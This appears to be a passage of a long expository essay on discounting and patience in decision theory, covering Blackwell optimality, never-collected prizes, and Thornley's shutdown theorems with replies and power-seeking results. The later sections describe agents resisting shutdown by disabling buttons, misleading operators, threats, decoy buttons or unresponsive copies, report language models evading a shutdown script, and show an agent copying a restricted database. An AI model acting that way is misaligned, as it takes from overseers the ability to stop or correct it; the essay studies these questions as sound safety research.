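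They also construct a process that shows how high the threshold can be. The agent can do nothing forever, or it can make attempts that each lose it 2W − 1 units. An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 random moves in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After one success it gets 1 unit per step forever. With n, W and M all equal to 10, each attempt loses 19 units and has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the agent should expect to lose 19 billion units before it succeeds. Trying is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is at least about 19 billion steps. An agent that cares only about the long-run average would start trying immediately.

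The general bound shows that a horizon of about 18 trillion steps is always long enough for a problem of this size. The bound and the example both grow as Mⁿ⁻¹, so the longest horizon needed is uncertain only by a factor of about a thousand. The growth rate is less certain when nothing is random. For rewards of a fixed size, the horizon needed grows no faster than e^(c√n log n), for some constant c, and in some problems it grows as fast as e^(c(n log n)^(1/3)). Both rates are faster than any power of n but slower than exponential.

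A good long-run average is an easier target in problems without randomness, where a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough. With ten states and rewards up to 10, that is 80,000 steps. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound for problems with randomness that is exact in some cases, but Allamigeon and colleagues point out that calculating it requires already knowing which policies have the best average. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, gave the first bounds for the standards between average and Blackwell optimality. They also improved the bound on the Blackwell threshold, but part of their argument relied on a published theorem that lacked a necessary condition. The 2026 paper, which all three co-wrote, repairs it.

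These worst cases may be rare. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) study two-player games without randomness, for which every known deterministic algorithm can take exponential time. They let an adversary choose the game and then add a little random noise to each reward. A variant of policy iteration, which improves a policy until no improvement is left, then takes only polynomial time on average. This holds for both discounted sums and long-run averages. The result doesn't extend to games with random moves, where earlier work found that policy iteration can still take more than polynomial time after the noise is added.

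### Learning a patient policy from experience

Suppose the agent no longer knows the rewards and probabilities and has to estimate them, and that B's later payments are 1 + θ per step, where θ is an unknown number that may be zero. If θ is positive, however small, B is Blackwell optimal, and the threshold is 10/(10 + θ), which approaches 1 as θ shrinks. If θ is zero or negative, A is Blackwell optimal because of its first payment of 10. At θ = 0, A is best for every δ, so the threshold jumps to 0. An agent with noisy estimates of the payments therefore can't safely use them to calculate how high its δ should be.

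Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, begin with a similar example and ask what an agent can learn in general. They assume the agent can get from any state to any other, since otherwise it might become trapped before seeing the good ones. Choosing the policy that looks best on the estimates doesn't always work. If θ is exactly zero, the estimate of θ will be slightly positive about half the time, no matter how much data the agent has, and each time the agent will wrongly choose B.

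Their algorithm, HOPE, avoids this by treating policies as tied if their estimated averages are close enough, and then comparing them by the next standard. After t observations the tolerance is t to the power −1/4. With 10,000 observations this is 0.1, while the typical error in an estimated average is around 0.01, so a true tie will almost always be treated as one. If θ is not zero, the tolerance eventually falls below it and the agent notices the difference. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for the long-run average, for Blackwell optimality and for every standard in between.

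However, the agent may never know when it has found the right policy. If θ is zero, no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive value that would make B better. Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can stop after a finite time and guarantee its answer, at any confidence level we choose, only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. Roughly, a policy is Bellman optimal if no other action in any state leads to a better long-run average, and no action that ties on the average does better on the total lead. When there is only one such policy, it is also the only Blackwell optimal policy, and they give a rule for when to stop.

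The condition for guaranteeing an answer is the same whether the agent wants Blackwell optimality or only the best long-run average. Even when θ is zero and A and B have the same average, an agent that wants only the best average can't guarantee its answer, because it doesn't know that θ is zero. If θ were slightly above or below zero, one of the two would have a lower average.

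## Why a perfectly patient agent may wait forever

An agent that can decide when to collect a prize has a different option for every step. If the prize keeps improving, a perfectly patient agent prefers collecting at each step to collecting at the one before, so it may keep waiting and never collect the prize.

### A prize that improves at every step

Suppose an agent can collect one prize, at any step, and gets no other utility. At step t the prize is worth t/(t + 1), so it starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 and then 3/4, and approaches 1 without reaching it. A perfectly patient agent (δ = 1) always does better by collecting one step later, so it has no best step. If it always waits one more step, it never collects and gets 0, which is less than it would get by collecting at any step.

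Perfectly patient agents that don't simply add up their utilities have the same problem, as long as they want more utility. They don't care when the prize comes, so they prefer a prize of 2/3 at step 2 to one of 1/2 at step 1. In every later pair of steps, they again prefer the later prize.

For an agent with a constant discount factor below 1, waiting from step t to step t + 1 multiplies the value of the prize by

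δ(t + 1)² / (t(t + 2)).

If the prize at step t is t/(t + 1) and the agent's discount factor is δ, waiting another step is better only while (t + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − δ), the agent's effective horizon. So the agent waits for roughly the square root of its horizon. With δ = 0.99, the horizon is 100, and steps 9 and 10 tie as best because the prize of 10/11 at step 10 is worth 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9 at step 9, the same as the prize at that step.

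| Discount factor | Best step | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| δ = 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| δ = 0.9999 | 99 or 100 | 0.99 |
| δ = 1 | none | none, if it always waits |

As δ approaches 1, the prize the agent collects also approaches 1, but an agent with δ = 1 that always waits gets nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on decision theory, calls this kind of break "discontinuity at infinity".

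### Koopmans, Pollock and Hutter

Economists encountered this problem in the theory of saving. A planner can hold consumption down to build up capital, then let people consume the capital in a splurge. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that it can always be better to delay the splurge further. In 1967 he called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", as quoted by Shiell (2005) in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*.

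Koopmans's paradox arises only if the planner doesn't discount, the population is growing, and the planner weights each period's utility by the number of people alive. Suppose the population grows by 2% a year and the splurge adds one unit of utility per person. If there are 100 people today, the splurge is worth 100 units now, 200 in 35 years and 400 in 70. The planner has to keep investing in the meantime so that capital per person doesn't fall, but the value of the splurge grows without limit.

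Koopmans found that an optimal path exists without discounting if the planner doesn't weight by population. He kept the totals finite by counting only the gap between each period's utility and the highest level the economy could sustain forever. Zero was the lowest discount rate for which an optimal path existed. A planner who weights by a population that grows at 2% is in effect applying δ = 1.02 to utility per person, which is more than perfect patience between periods. But this planner treats people equally, which Shiell considers more compelling than treating periods equally. Someone who rejects discounting because it is unfair to future people therefore can't easily dismiss the paradox.

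The philosopher John Pollock posed a version without any population in a 1983 article, "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?". Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces the puzzle. Fine wine normally improves for a time and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, so when should we drink it? The puzzle doesn't mention discounting, and it works whether or not the wine's quality has an upper limit. If there is a limit, the wine resembles the prize above. If each year of waiting instead raises the utility of drinking it by 2%, even an agent with a yearly δ of 0.99 will keep waiting, because every further year multiplies the wine's value by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01.

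Hutter asked how far ahead an ideal artificial agent should plan. His theoretical agent, AIXI, maximises expected reward across all environments a computer program could generate, giving simpler ones more weight. The planning horizon was the only important choice this definition left open. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he found an environment where an infinite horizon leads to the worst possible result.

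*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's later account of the theory, describes this environment in terms of work and holidays. An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days off, and only days off bring reward. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100; if it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first. Despite the passage's heading, "Immortal agents are lazy", an agent that takes this reasoning to the limit therefore works forever.

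Hutter's 2006 paper on discounting contains the simpler prize, with slightly different step numbering. An agent with a fixed lifespan collects at its last step, so the collection date moves later without limit as the lifespan grows. Hutter also considers a horizon that always lies the same number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon never collects because it keeps abandoning its plan, whereas a perfectly patient agent ranks the dates in the same order at every step, but for every date there is a better one.

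Hutter's holiday environment is unusual because work can pay off after an arbitrarily long delay. He conjectured that an infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour in environments without such long-range effects, and he was unsure whether the exact horizon matters at all as long as it is very large.

### Is patience at fault, or the choice?

One explanation is that perfect patience is a defective preference. The prize example seems to support this, because any constant δ below 1 gives the agent a best step. The other explanation is that none of the agent's options is best, which would be a problem for any agent that wants more.

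Suppose the agent loses the prize if it hasn't collected it by step 1,000. A perfectly patient agent now has a best step to collect the prize, the last one, and gets 1000/1001. It is as patient as before, so patience alone can't explain why it had no best step without the deadline.

The problem can also arise without any delay. Suppose an agent may name any whole number n and immediately receives n/(n + 1) units. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 has no best answer, because naming n + 1 always gives more than naming n. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) gives a similar example in which God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. If you always want to live longer, no length of time is the best choice.

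The choice set doesn't fully explain why a perfectly patient agent has no best collection date, because an agent with δ = 0.99 has a best date in the same set. The only drawback of waiting in this problem is the delay, and a perfectly patient agent gives delay no weight. Koopmans similarly concluded from his growth model that we can't choose ethical principles separately from studying what is feasible, because we might end up in a "search for a nonexistent optimum".

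A deadline doesn't resolve every objection to perfect patience. If the deadline is at step 1,000,000, a perfectly patient agent could have 0.91 units at step 10, but it waits 999,990 more steps to gain another 0.09. Someone who finds this absurd is objecting to temporal neutrality itself. A defender of neutrality can reply that the agent loses nothing by waiting, since by assumption it gets no other utility and runs no risk of losing the payoff.

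Neither diagnosis explains why the agent should end up with nothing. It ranks never collecting below every other option, so waiting forever goes against its own preferences. It waits anyway because at each step it compares collecting now with collecting at the next step, and assumes it will collect then. Arntzenius and colleagues find a similar mistake in a story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell. The man always accepts, so he stays in Hell forever. Before taking the first offer, he should have asked which later ones he would accept.

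But the waiting agent has no policy that it would want to follow at every step, whereas the agent with a two-step horizon had two for the same prizes. Suppose the waiting agent's policy is to collect at step 50. If the policy also includes collecting at some later step, in case the agent is still waiting, then the agent does better by waiting at step 50. If the policy is never to collect after step 50, then an agent still waiting at step 51 does better by collecting. A policy of never collecting fails too, because collecting at any step would be better.

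Hutter's holiday example differs from the earlier ones because an immortal agent has an excellent plan. It can work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has rested on 385 of 440 days, and its share of days off tends to 100%. No plan has a higher long-run average, so this one is optimal for an agent that judges plans by that average. Working forever looks optimal only if we find the best plan for each finite lifetime and then let the lifetime grow.

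### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is a little discounting. With δ = 0.9999, the agent collects at step 99 or 100 and misses only about 1% of the highest possible prize. But if the same discount factor applies to everything else the agent cares about, utility 100,000 steps away gets less than 0.005% of the weight of utility now. The designer also has to choose the factor. Hutter says that every form of damping introduces a time scale, and for this reason he calls exponential discounting "no real solution" in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Discounting also works only if it eventually reduces the prize's value faster than the prize grows. It always does when utility has an upper limit, but for a wine that improves by 2% a year, δ has to be below about 0.98.

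Hutter's date-based weights, 1/(k(k + 1)) for date k, need no fixed time scale. An agent with these weights that meets the prize problem at age 1 collects immediately and gets 1/2. One that meets it at age 100 collects at the seventh step and gets 7/8, and one that meets it at age 10,000 collects at the seventieth and gets 70/71. Such agents always collect eventually, but a young one settles for much less than an old one offered the same prizes. Lamont and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a growing horizon affected when an agent collected distant rewards.

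A deadline keeps the agent neutral between all the steps before it, but makes the agent ignore everything after it. The agent also has to be certain of the date, because it plans to collect at the last possible step and gets nothing if it is one step late. Hutter points out that we usually don't know an agent's lifetime in advance, since how long we let it run depends on how well it performs. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of losing the prize at each step, it chooses as if δ were 0.99 and collects at step 9 or 10. But if the prize grows by 2% a step, this risk doesn't stop the agent from waiting forever, because waiting always raises its expected utility, even though an agent that keeps waiting will almost certainly lose the prize.

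Shiell removes options from Koopmans's problem in a different way, by allowing only paths on which consumption per person never falls. This excludes splurges, since consumption has to drop after one. An optimal path then exists even with population weighting and no discounting. However, more consumption is no longer always better, and later generations must accept a limit on theirs even when one of them could consume more.

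An agent could instead settle for a good enough prize, for example by collecting once it reaches 0.99, at step 99. The agent then knowingly takes less than it could get one step later. When utility has an upper limit, the loss is small, and Arntzenius and colleagues suggest, as a rough guideline, picking a large number. When utility has no limit, any threshold is arbitrary, and an agent that stops there gives up an unlimited amount. They think we should then stop asking which choice is rational and just rank the choices, so that asking for two years of life is better than asking for one.

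Settling for good enough also requires the agent to stop at the threshold, although at step 99 it would still rather wait. It could make sure it stops by binding itself to a date in advance. A hyperbolic discounter binds itself because its preferences will change, but this agent's preferences stay the same. Arntzenius and colleagues use the case of Eve to show why binding can still help. Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whichever other pieces she takes, taking one more gives her more apple and never causes her expulsion by itself.

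If Eve can bind herself, she can take the first million pieces and no more. No number is best, so she still has to settle for one that is good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view, she then suffers because she can't bind herself, "not for [her] irrationality".

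Eve's commitment has to be extremely reliable. If she has even a one in ten million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. The agent waiting for a prize can manage with a much less reliable commitment, because collecting ends the problem and the commitment only has to hold at the chosen step. If it has bound itself to collect at step 1,000, it would gain only about a millionth of a unit by waiting one more step. But binding itself also means it can't switch if it later learns something that makes another step better.

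Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the defence of standard decision theory that Arntzenius and colleagues base on such cases. They hold that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this principle would have surprising consequences in other debates about decision theory. If he is right, the fact that an agent can maximise perfectly at each step and never collect the prize counts against that rule. A rule to stop at 0.99 would avoid that disaster, but it would require the agent to refuse a slightly better prize at the next step.

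## Patience and the shutdown button

An agent that gives up utility now for more later has to be running when the later utility arrives. If someone might switch it off before then, it can have a reason to stop them, and that reason is stronger the more weight it gives to later steps. Thornley studies this conflict as part of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals well.

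His First Theorem covers situations where the agent's action changes only the chance that someone presses the button. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed. But interfering with a button usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent will often interfere despite losing these resources.

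### The Third Theorem

Besides patience, the theorem has four conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at each timestep and the same shutdown date.
- Completeness: of any two options, the agent weakly prefers one to the other, so if it prefers neither, it is indifferent.
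- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.

Suppose the agent is patient at a starting trajectory X = ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩. Then it prefers X⁺ = ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to X, and prefers X to X⁻ = ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩. Let S = ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, which is X cut short just before the later utility j. By Completeness, there are three cases.

1. The agent prefers X to S. It also prefers X⁺ to X, so by Transitivity it prefers X⁺ to S. It is willing to give up e at the earlier step if that prevents the shutdown and brings the later utilities in X⁺.
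2. The agent prefers S to X. It also prefers X to X⁻, so it prefers S to X⁻. S contains e less utility at the earlier step than X⁻ does, so the agent is willing to give up e to cause its own shutdown.
3. The agent is indifferent between X and S. Then it prefers X⁺ to S and also prefers S to X⁻, so it is willing to pay in both directions.

An agent with δ = 0.9 that adds up its utilities illustrates all three. Let e = 1 and k = l = 2, and suppose utility is negative at a step where the agent's errors undo more work than it completes. In each case the alternative is ⟨6, shutdown⟩, worth 6.

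| Starting trajectory | Value | Resulting preference | What the agent gives up 1 unit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨6, 2⟩ | 7.8 | ⟨5, 4⟩, worth 8.6, over ⟨6, shutdown⟩ | preventing shutdown |
| ⟨6, −2⟩ | 4.2 | ⟨6, shutdown⟩ over ⟨7, −4⟩, worth 3.4 | causing shutdown |
| ⟨6, 0⟩ | 6 | ⟨5, 2⟩, worth 6.8, over ⟨6, shutdown⟩, and ⟨6, shutdown⟩ over ⟨7, −2⟩, worth 5.2 | either one |

A minimally patient agent is patient in at least one such trade, so in at least one case it would give up utility to prevent or cause its shutdown. That alone is not very worrying, since the trade might never come up. But useful agents have to be patient in many trades, and the theorem applies to each trade separately.

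### How much a patient agent will give up

Thornley returns to the fact-finding agent that prefers ⟨0, 101⟩ to ⟨50, 0⟩, which requires δ to be above about 0.495 if the discount factor is constant. This agent is also indifferent to an extra step in which it finds nothing, so it must prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. If it could prevent the shutdown by using all the resources that would have found 50 facts at the first step, it would do so.

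A more patient agent will give up more now for the same gain later. An agent with discount factor δ will give up anything less than 101δ facts now to get 101 facts at the next step. This limit is about 50 facts if δ = 0.5, 91 if δ = 0.9 and 100 if δ = 0.99.

A fairly patient agent and a very patient one differ little over one step, but they differ much more if preventing the shutdown lets the agent run indefinitely. Suppose an agent finds ten facts per step and will shut down after m steps. It could instead spend all m steps disabling the button, finding nothing, and then find ten facts per step forever. The first option is worth 10(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ) and the second is worth 10δᵐ/(1 − δ), so the agent disables the button if δᵐ is above one half. It therefore gives up everything it could find before the shutdown if the remaining time is shorter than its half-life, the delay at which utility loses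 half its weight. That is up to 6 steps if δ = 0.9, 68 if δ = 0.99 and 692 if δ = 0.999. An agent with δ = 1 would disable the button however long it took.

The argument also depends on the premise that useful agents are patient. Thornley says that an agent must generally be at least minimally patient to be at least minimally useful, and that a more patient agent can be more useful. This is plausible for work that takes many steps, such as building an index before searching. It is less clear for an agent that answers one question at a time, or for one whose designers judge the long-term merit of each step and reward it accordingly. Either agent might do useful work without giving any weight to the future.

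### What the sacrifice buys

The fact-finding agent gives up 50 facts to find 101 later, and it avoids shutdown because it has to stay on to find them. It would give up the same 50 facts if nobody threatened to shut it down, because it prefers ⟨0, 101⟩ to ⟨50, 0⟩.

In the third case of the proof, the agent with δ = 0.9 is indifferent between ⟨6, 0⟩ and ⟨6, shutdown⟩, so it would give up nothing merely to keep running. It prefers ⟨5, 2⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩ only because of the two extra units at the second step. The theorem therefore shows that a patient agent will give up utility now for some combination of staying on and a later gain, or for some combination of shutting down and avoiding a later loss, but not that it will do so merely to avoid shutdown.

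Whether the agent ever meets such an offer depends on its circumstances. The agent with δ = 0.01 needs more than 100 facts at the next step for each one it gives up. If it can find at most ten facts per step, its endless future is worth only about a tenth of a fact to it, so it would give up very little to protect its button. The agents that trade their remaining time for an endless future don't need to find more facts per step. They find ten per step whether or not they disable the button, and the additional steps alone make the sacrifice worthwhile. So there is still reason to worry about a patient agent with a lot to do, but how much depends on the agent's prospects as well as on the theorem.

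One reader of the paper told Thornley that the Third Theorem added nothing to a simple argument. If an agent is ever willing to give something up early for a later gain, and it expects to gain or lose by staying on, then it will give something up to get the gain or avoid the loss. The reader also thought that the formal presentation obscured this idea. Thornley replied that the theorems are slow and detailed, but that the detail helps to guide the search for solutions. Thinking about the Second and Third Theorems first led him to consider agents with incomplete preferences, and the reader conceded that in that case the theorem had served its purpose.

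The complaint is fair in that the proof is easy and takes only a few lines. But the short version skips the case in which the agent is indifferent between staying on and shutting down, where the result depends entirely on the later gain. Writing out the cases also shows where the argument uses Completeness. If the agent neither preferred one of X and S to the other nor was indifferent between them, none of the three cases would apply.

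### What a request to shut down changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's argument leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

He gives two reasons why a request could change what an agent does. First, it changes the agent's beliefs. If people who can see what the agent is doing urgently want it to stop, this is evidence that carrying on could have very bad consequences. Second, it changes the agent's options. Before the request, the agent might be indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it interfered with its button. Afterwards, one of them also involves disobeying someone, which an agent that cares about human preferences has a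 reason to avoid.

Thorstad discusses only the First Theorem, and only one of his two points violates its conditions. A change of belief violates none of them, but it can make the agent prefer shutting down, and the theorem then implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown. Thorstad doesn't count this as a failure, because he wants to prevent catastrophes and sees no harm in an agent that helps to stop itself from causing one. Caring about the request does violate a condition, because the theorem requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did about the button.

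Neither point challenges Completeness, which the Second and Third Theorems need. An agent that cares about requests might violate the Third Theorem's Pareto Indifference condition, because it could discover the same number of facts in two trajectories and still prefer the one in which it obeyed. But if we count disobedience as a loss of utility at the step where it happens, the condition and the theorem hold again. The agent will then still give up utility to influence its shutdown in some cases, though a request may make it do so to cause shutdown rather than prevent it.

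Patience can make an agent more responsive to a shutdown request. Suppose an agent finds ten facts per step forever, each worth one unit of utility, and comes to believe because of a request that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100,000 units 100 steps from now. If δ = 0.99, the later facts are worth 990 and the discounted expected loss is about 3,660, so the agent wants to shut down. If δ = 0.9, the facts are worth 90 and the loss is only about 0.3, so the agent wants to keep running. The impatient agent has less to gain from resisting shutdown, but it also gives almost no weight to a warning about the distant future.

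This depends on the agent counting the harm as a loss. Thornley argues that it could be difficult to create agents that always do what we want, so we should have a way to shut down those that don't. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what we want can still care enough about us to heed an emphatic warning and avoid causing a catastrophe. He is right that the theorems don't show that agents will be too indifferent to do so. But they don't rule it out either, and a designer who wants a reliable shutdown button has to consider agents that turned out badly.

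Some experimental evidence suggests that requests matter. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that the three models they tested stopped resisting shutdown once they were told how to shut down.

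These results fit Thorstad's view that an agent's behaviour can change when someone clearly asks it to stop. They also show that one fairly clear request wasn't enough for every model. They are weak evidence about patience, because the models had an assigned task to finish and nobody measured how much they would give up for later gains.

### Goals chosen at random

The fact-finding agent can pursue its goal further by staying on. Other researchers have asked how common such goals are. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues showed that most reward functions give an agent an incentive to seek power, which here roughly means keeping its options open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that results of this kind rest on symmetry assumptions and cover most reward functions, not all.

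A small example shows how patience can strengthen this incentive. Suppose an agent can enter a room that stands for shutdown, or a hallway that leads at the next step to any of three other rooms. The agent can never leave a room once it enters. We assign five different rewards at random to the four rooms and the hallway, and the agent gets a place's reward at every step it spends there. If δ = 0, the agent compares only the shutdown room with the hallway, so it chooses the hallway half the time. If δ is close enough to 1, only the reward of its final room matters. The best of the four rooms lies beyond the hallway three times out of four, so the agent avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

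*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends this kind of result to agents that learn a goal from training. An agent's behaviour in training usually fits many goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one goal at random from all those that fit its training. It then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't reach any state it visited in training. Its training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards it attaches to anything it can reach.

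Their proof compares goals in pairs. The agent visits the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Let V be the number of visits it can expect to make to one of these states, with each visit discounted by its delay. Suppose that under some goal the best choice is to shut down, for a reward r, even though the agent could visit the other state for a reward q each time. Then r must be at least Vq, so if V is above 1, r is larger than q. Now swap the two rewards. Shutting down is worth q and carrying on is worth at least Vr, which is more, so the agent carries on. (Both values have the same one-step discount, which cancels.)

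If n different states have V above 1, each goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown, and no two of these goals share a counterpart. At least n out of every n + 1 goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A higher discount factor δ increases n by bringing more states above the threshold. Suppose an agent can reach one state at the first step, another at the tenth and a third at the hundredth, and can stay in whichever it reaches. The first has V above 1 for any positive δ, the second needs δ above about 0.82, and the third needs δ above about 0.97.

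| Discount factor | States with V above 1 | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| δ = 0.9 | 2 | 2/3 |
| δ = 0.99 | 3 | 3/4 |

Two of the assumptions make staying on look attractive. No reward is negative, so staying on never makes things worse, and the agent gets the shutdown reward only once. If it got that reward at every later step, greater patience would raise the value of shutting down as well.

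Thorstad rejects a different assumption, that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He imagines coming across someone's unattended pet albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal will walk away, even if she has never seen an albino snake, and adding more bad options hardly makes her less likely to walk away. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an artificial agent would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and every further option would make walking away less likely. Thorstad says this doesn't describe current systems, which learn general features such as theft and apply them in new situations. They could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

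This is a strong objection to using n/(n + 1) as the probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and want later work to relax it. *The Veto Variable* adds that their result still assumes training gives the agent some goal, and notes that Turner has himself argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. But Thorstad's objection doesn't remove the effect of patience under a given goal. If the agent wants to be in a state it can keep returning to, a higher discount factor still makes staying on more valuable relative to a single visit to the shutdown state.

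### Less patience or a higher price

Thornley suggests that designers could make agents impatient by giving them less reward for facts they discover later. He thinks this seems promising, but more impatient agents are less useful, and an agent with any patience left is willing to give up some utility now to manipulate the button. For the approach to work, people must be able to make manipulation take more utility than the agent is willing to give up.

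For an agent that finds ten facts per step, all the steps from the next one onward are together worth 90 facts if δ = 0.9 and 990 if δ = 0.99. If disabling the button means losing the equivalent of 100 facts, only the second agent disables it. But the first agent would also spend at most one step rebuilding its search tools, while the second would spend up to 18. To get the more patient agent's work without its interference, designers would have to make the loss from disabling the button about ten times as large.

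It is hard to guarantee that an agent must give up a lot of utility to avoid shutdown, because a capable agent may find a method that requires giving up little. Thornley mentions that the agent could hide behaviour that people wouldn't like, talk them out of pressing the button, make threats, create a decoy button, or build versions of itself that don't respond to the button. Making the agent give up a lot of utility to break the physical button doesn't help if it can mislead an operator in one step.

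Designers could also try to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. In effect, this increases what the agent gives up by interfering. The agent with δ = 0.99 would leave the button alone if it disliked interfering by more than the equivalent of 990 facts. Thornley worries that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, which would give a patient agent a reason to look for others. He also worries that the dislike might be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later sees an unusually large opportunity. He says nobody yet understands these systems well enough to check for either problem.

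### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Patience leads to trouble in the Third Theorem because the agent compares trajectories in which it shuts down at different times. One could instead try to create an agent that has preferences only between trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps. Such an agent can prefer finding five facts to finding four when both trajectories are the same length, but it never prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one, or vice versa.

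An agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories has to violate Completeness, as Thornley's Second Theorem shows. Suppose an agent can find zero to five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer at each length. That gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because an agent that is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two must prefer the short one to a long one with only one. In the other 30 or more pairs, it has a preference about when it shuts down. An agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories has no preference in any of the 36 pairs. It isn't indifferent either, since adding a fact to one trajectory in a pair still doesn't make the agent prefer that trajectory.

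The Third Theorem no longer applies to this agent. The agent has no preference between X and S, X⁺ and S, or X⁻ and S, because the two options in each pair have different lengths. But it can be as patient as its designers like within each length. It can prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩, or even ⟨0, 51, shutdown⟩, to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, and still have no preference between any of these and ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

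In practice, an agent doesn't know when it will shut down, so it has to choose between actions that each make several lengths of run possible. Suppose that if it leaves the button alone, it finds ten facts at the first step and has a 10% chance of running for a second step and finding ten more. If it interferes, it finds nine facts at the first step but has a 90% chance of running for the second step and finding ten more. An agent that maximises the expected total interferes, because 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 is more than 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11. Another agent might compare the actions separately for each length. For that agent, interfering gives nine facts instead of ten if it shuts down after the first step, and 19 instead of 20 if it doesn't. Interfering is worse either way, so it leaves the button alone.

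Long projects need a further rule, because an investment that pays off at the second step is worse if the agent shuts down before then and better if it doesn't. The agent could give each possible trajectory length a fixed weight, such as 0.1 for one step, 0.09 for two, 0.081 for three, and so on. A fact found at step t counts in every trajectory that lasts at least t steps, so facts found at successive steps get total weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81, and so on. The agent then invests exactly as an agent with δ = 0.9 would, and weights that fall more slowly make it more patient. But unlike an agent that doesn't discount and may not survive, it would give up nothing for a better chance of survival, because its actions don't change the weights.

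The same fixed weights make the agent reckless. Suppose it would normally find one fact at the first step and 100 at the second. Copying a restricted database would yield two facts at the first step instead of one, but the operators would then almost certainly shut the agent down before the second. The agent copies the database anyway, because doing so gives it one more fact for each possible length, 2 instead of 1 if it runs for one step and 102 instead of 101 if it runs for two. The operators can at least shut it down afterwards and retrain it, since it won't give up any facts to stop them.

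The agent also doesn't avoid interfering with the shutdown button when it loses no utility by interfering. It may put a new server in the most convenient place even if that blocks the button. It could also build other agents that, unlike it, have a preference about shutdown and resist it.

### Training agents to ignore length

To train such preferences, Thornley et al. (2025, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*) and Cullen et al. (2026, *Towards shutdownable agents*) gave agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents can't see or remember which lengths they chose before, so they can't alternate between them, and the best they can do is choose at random.

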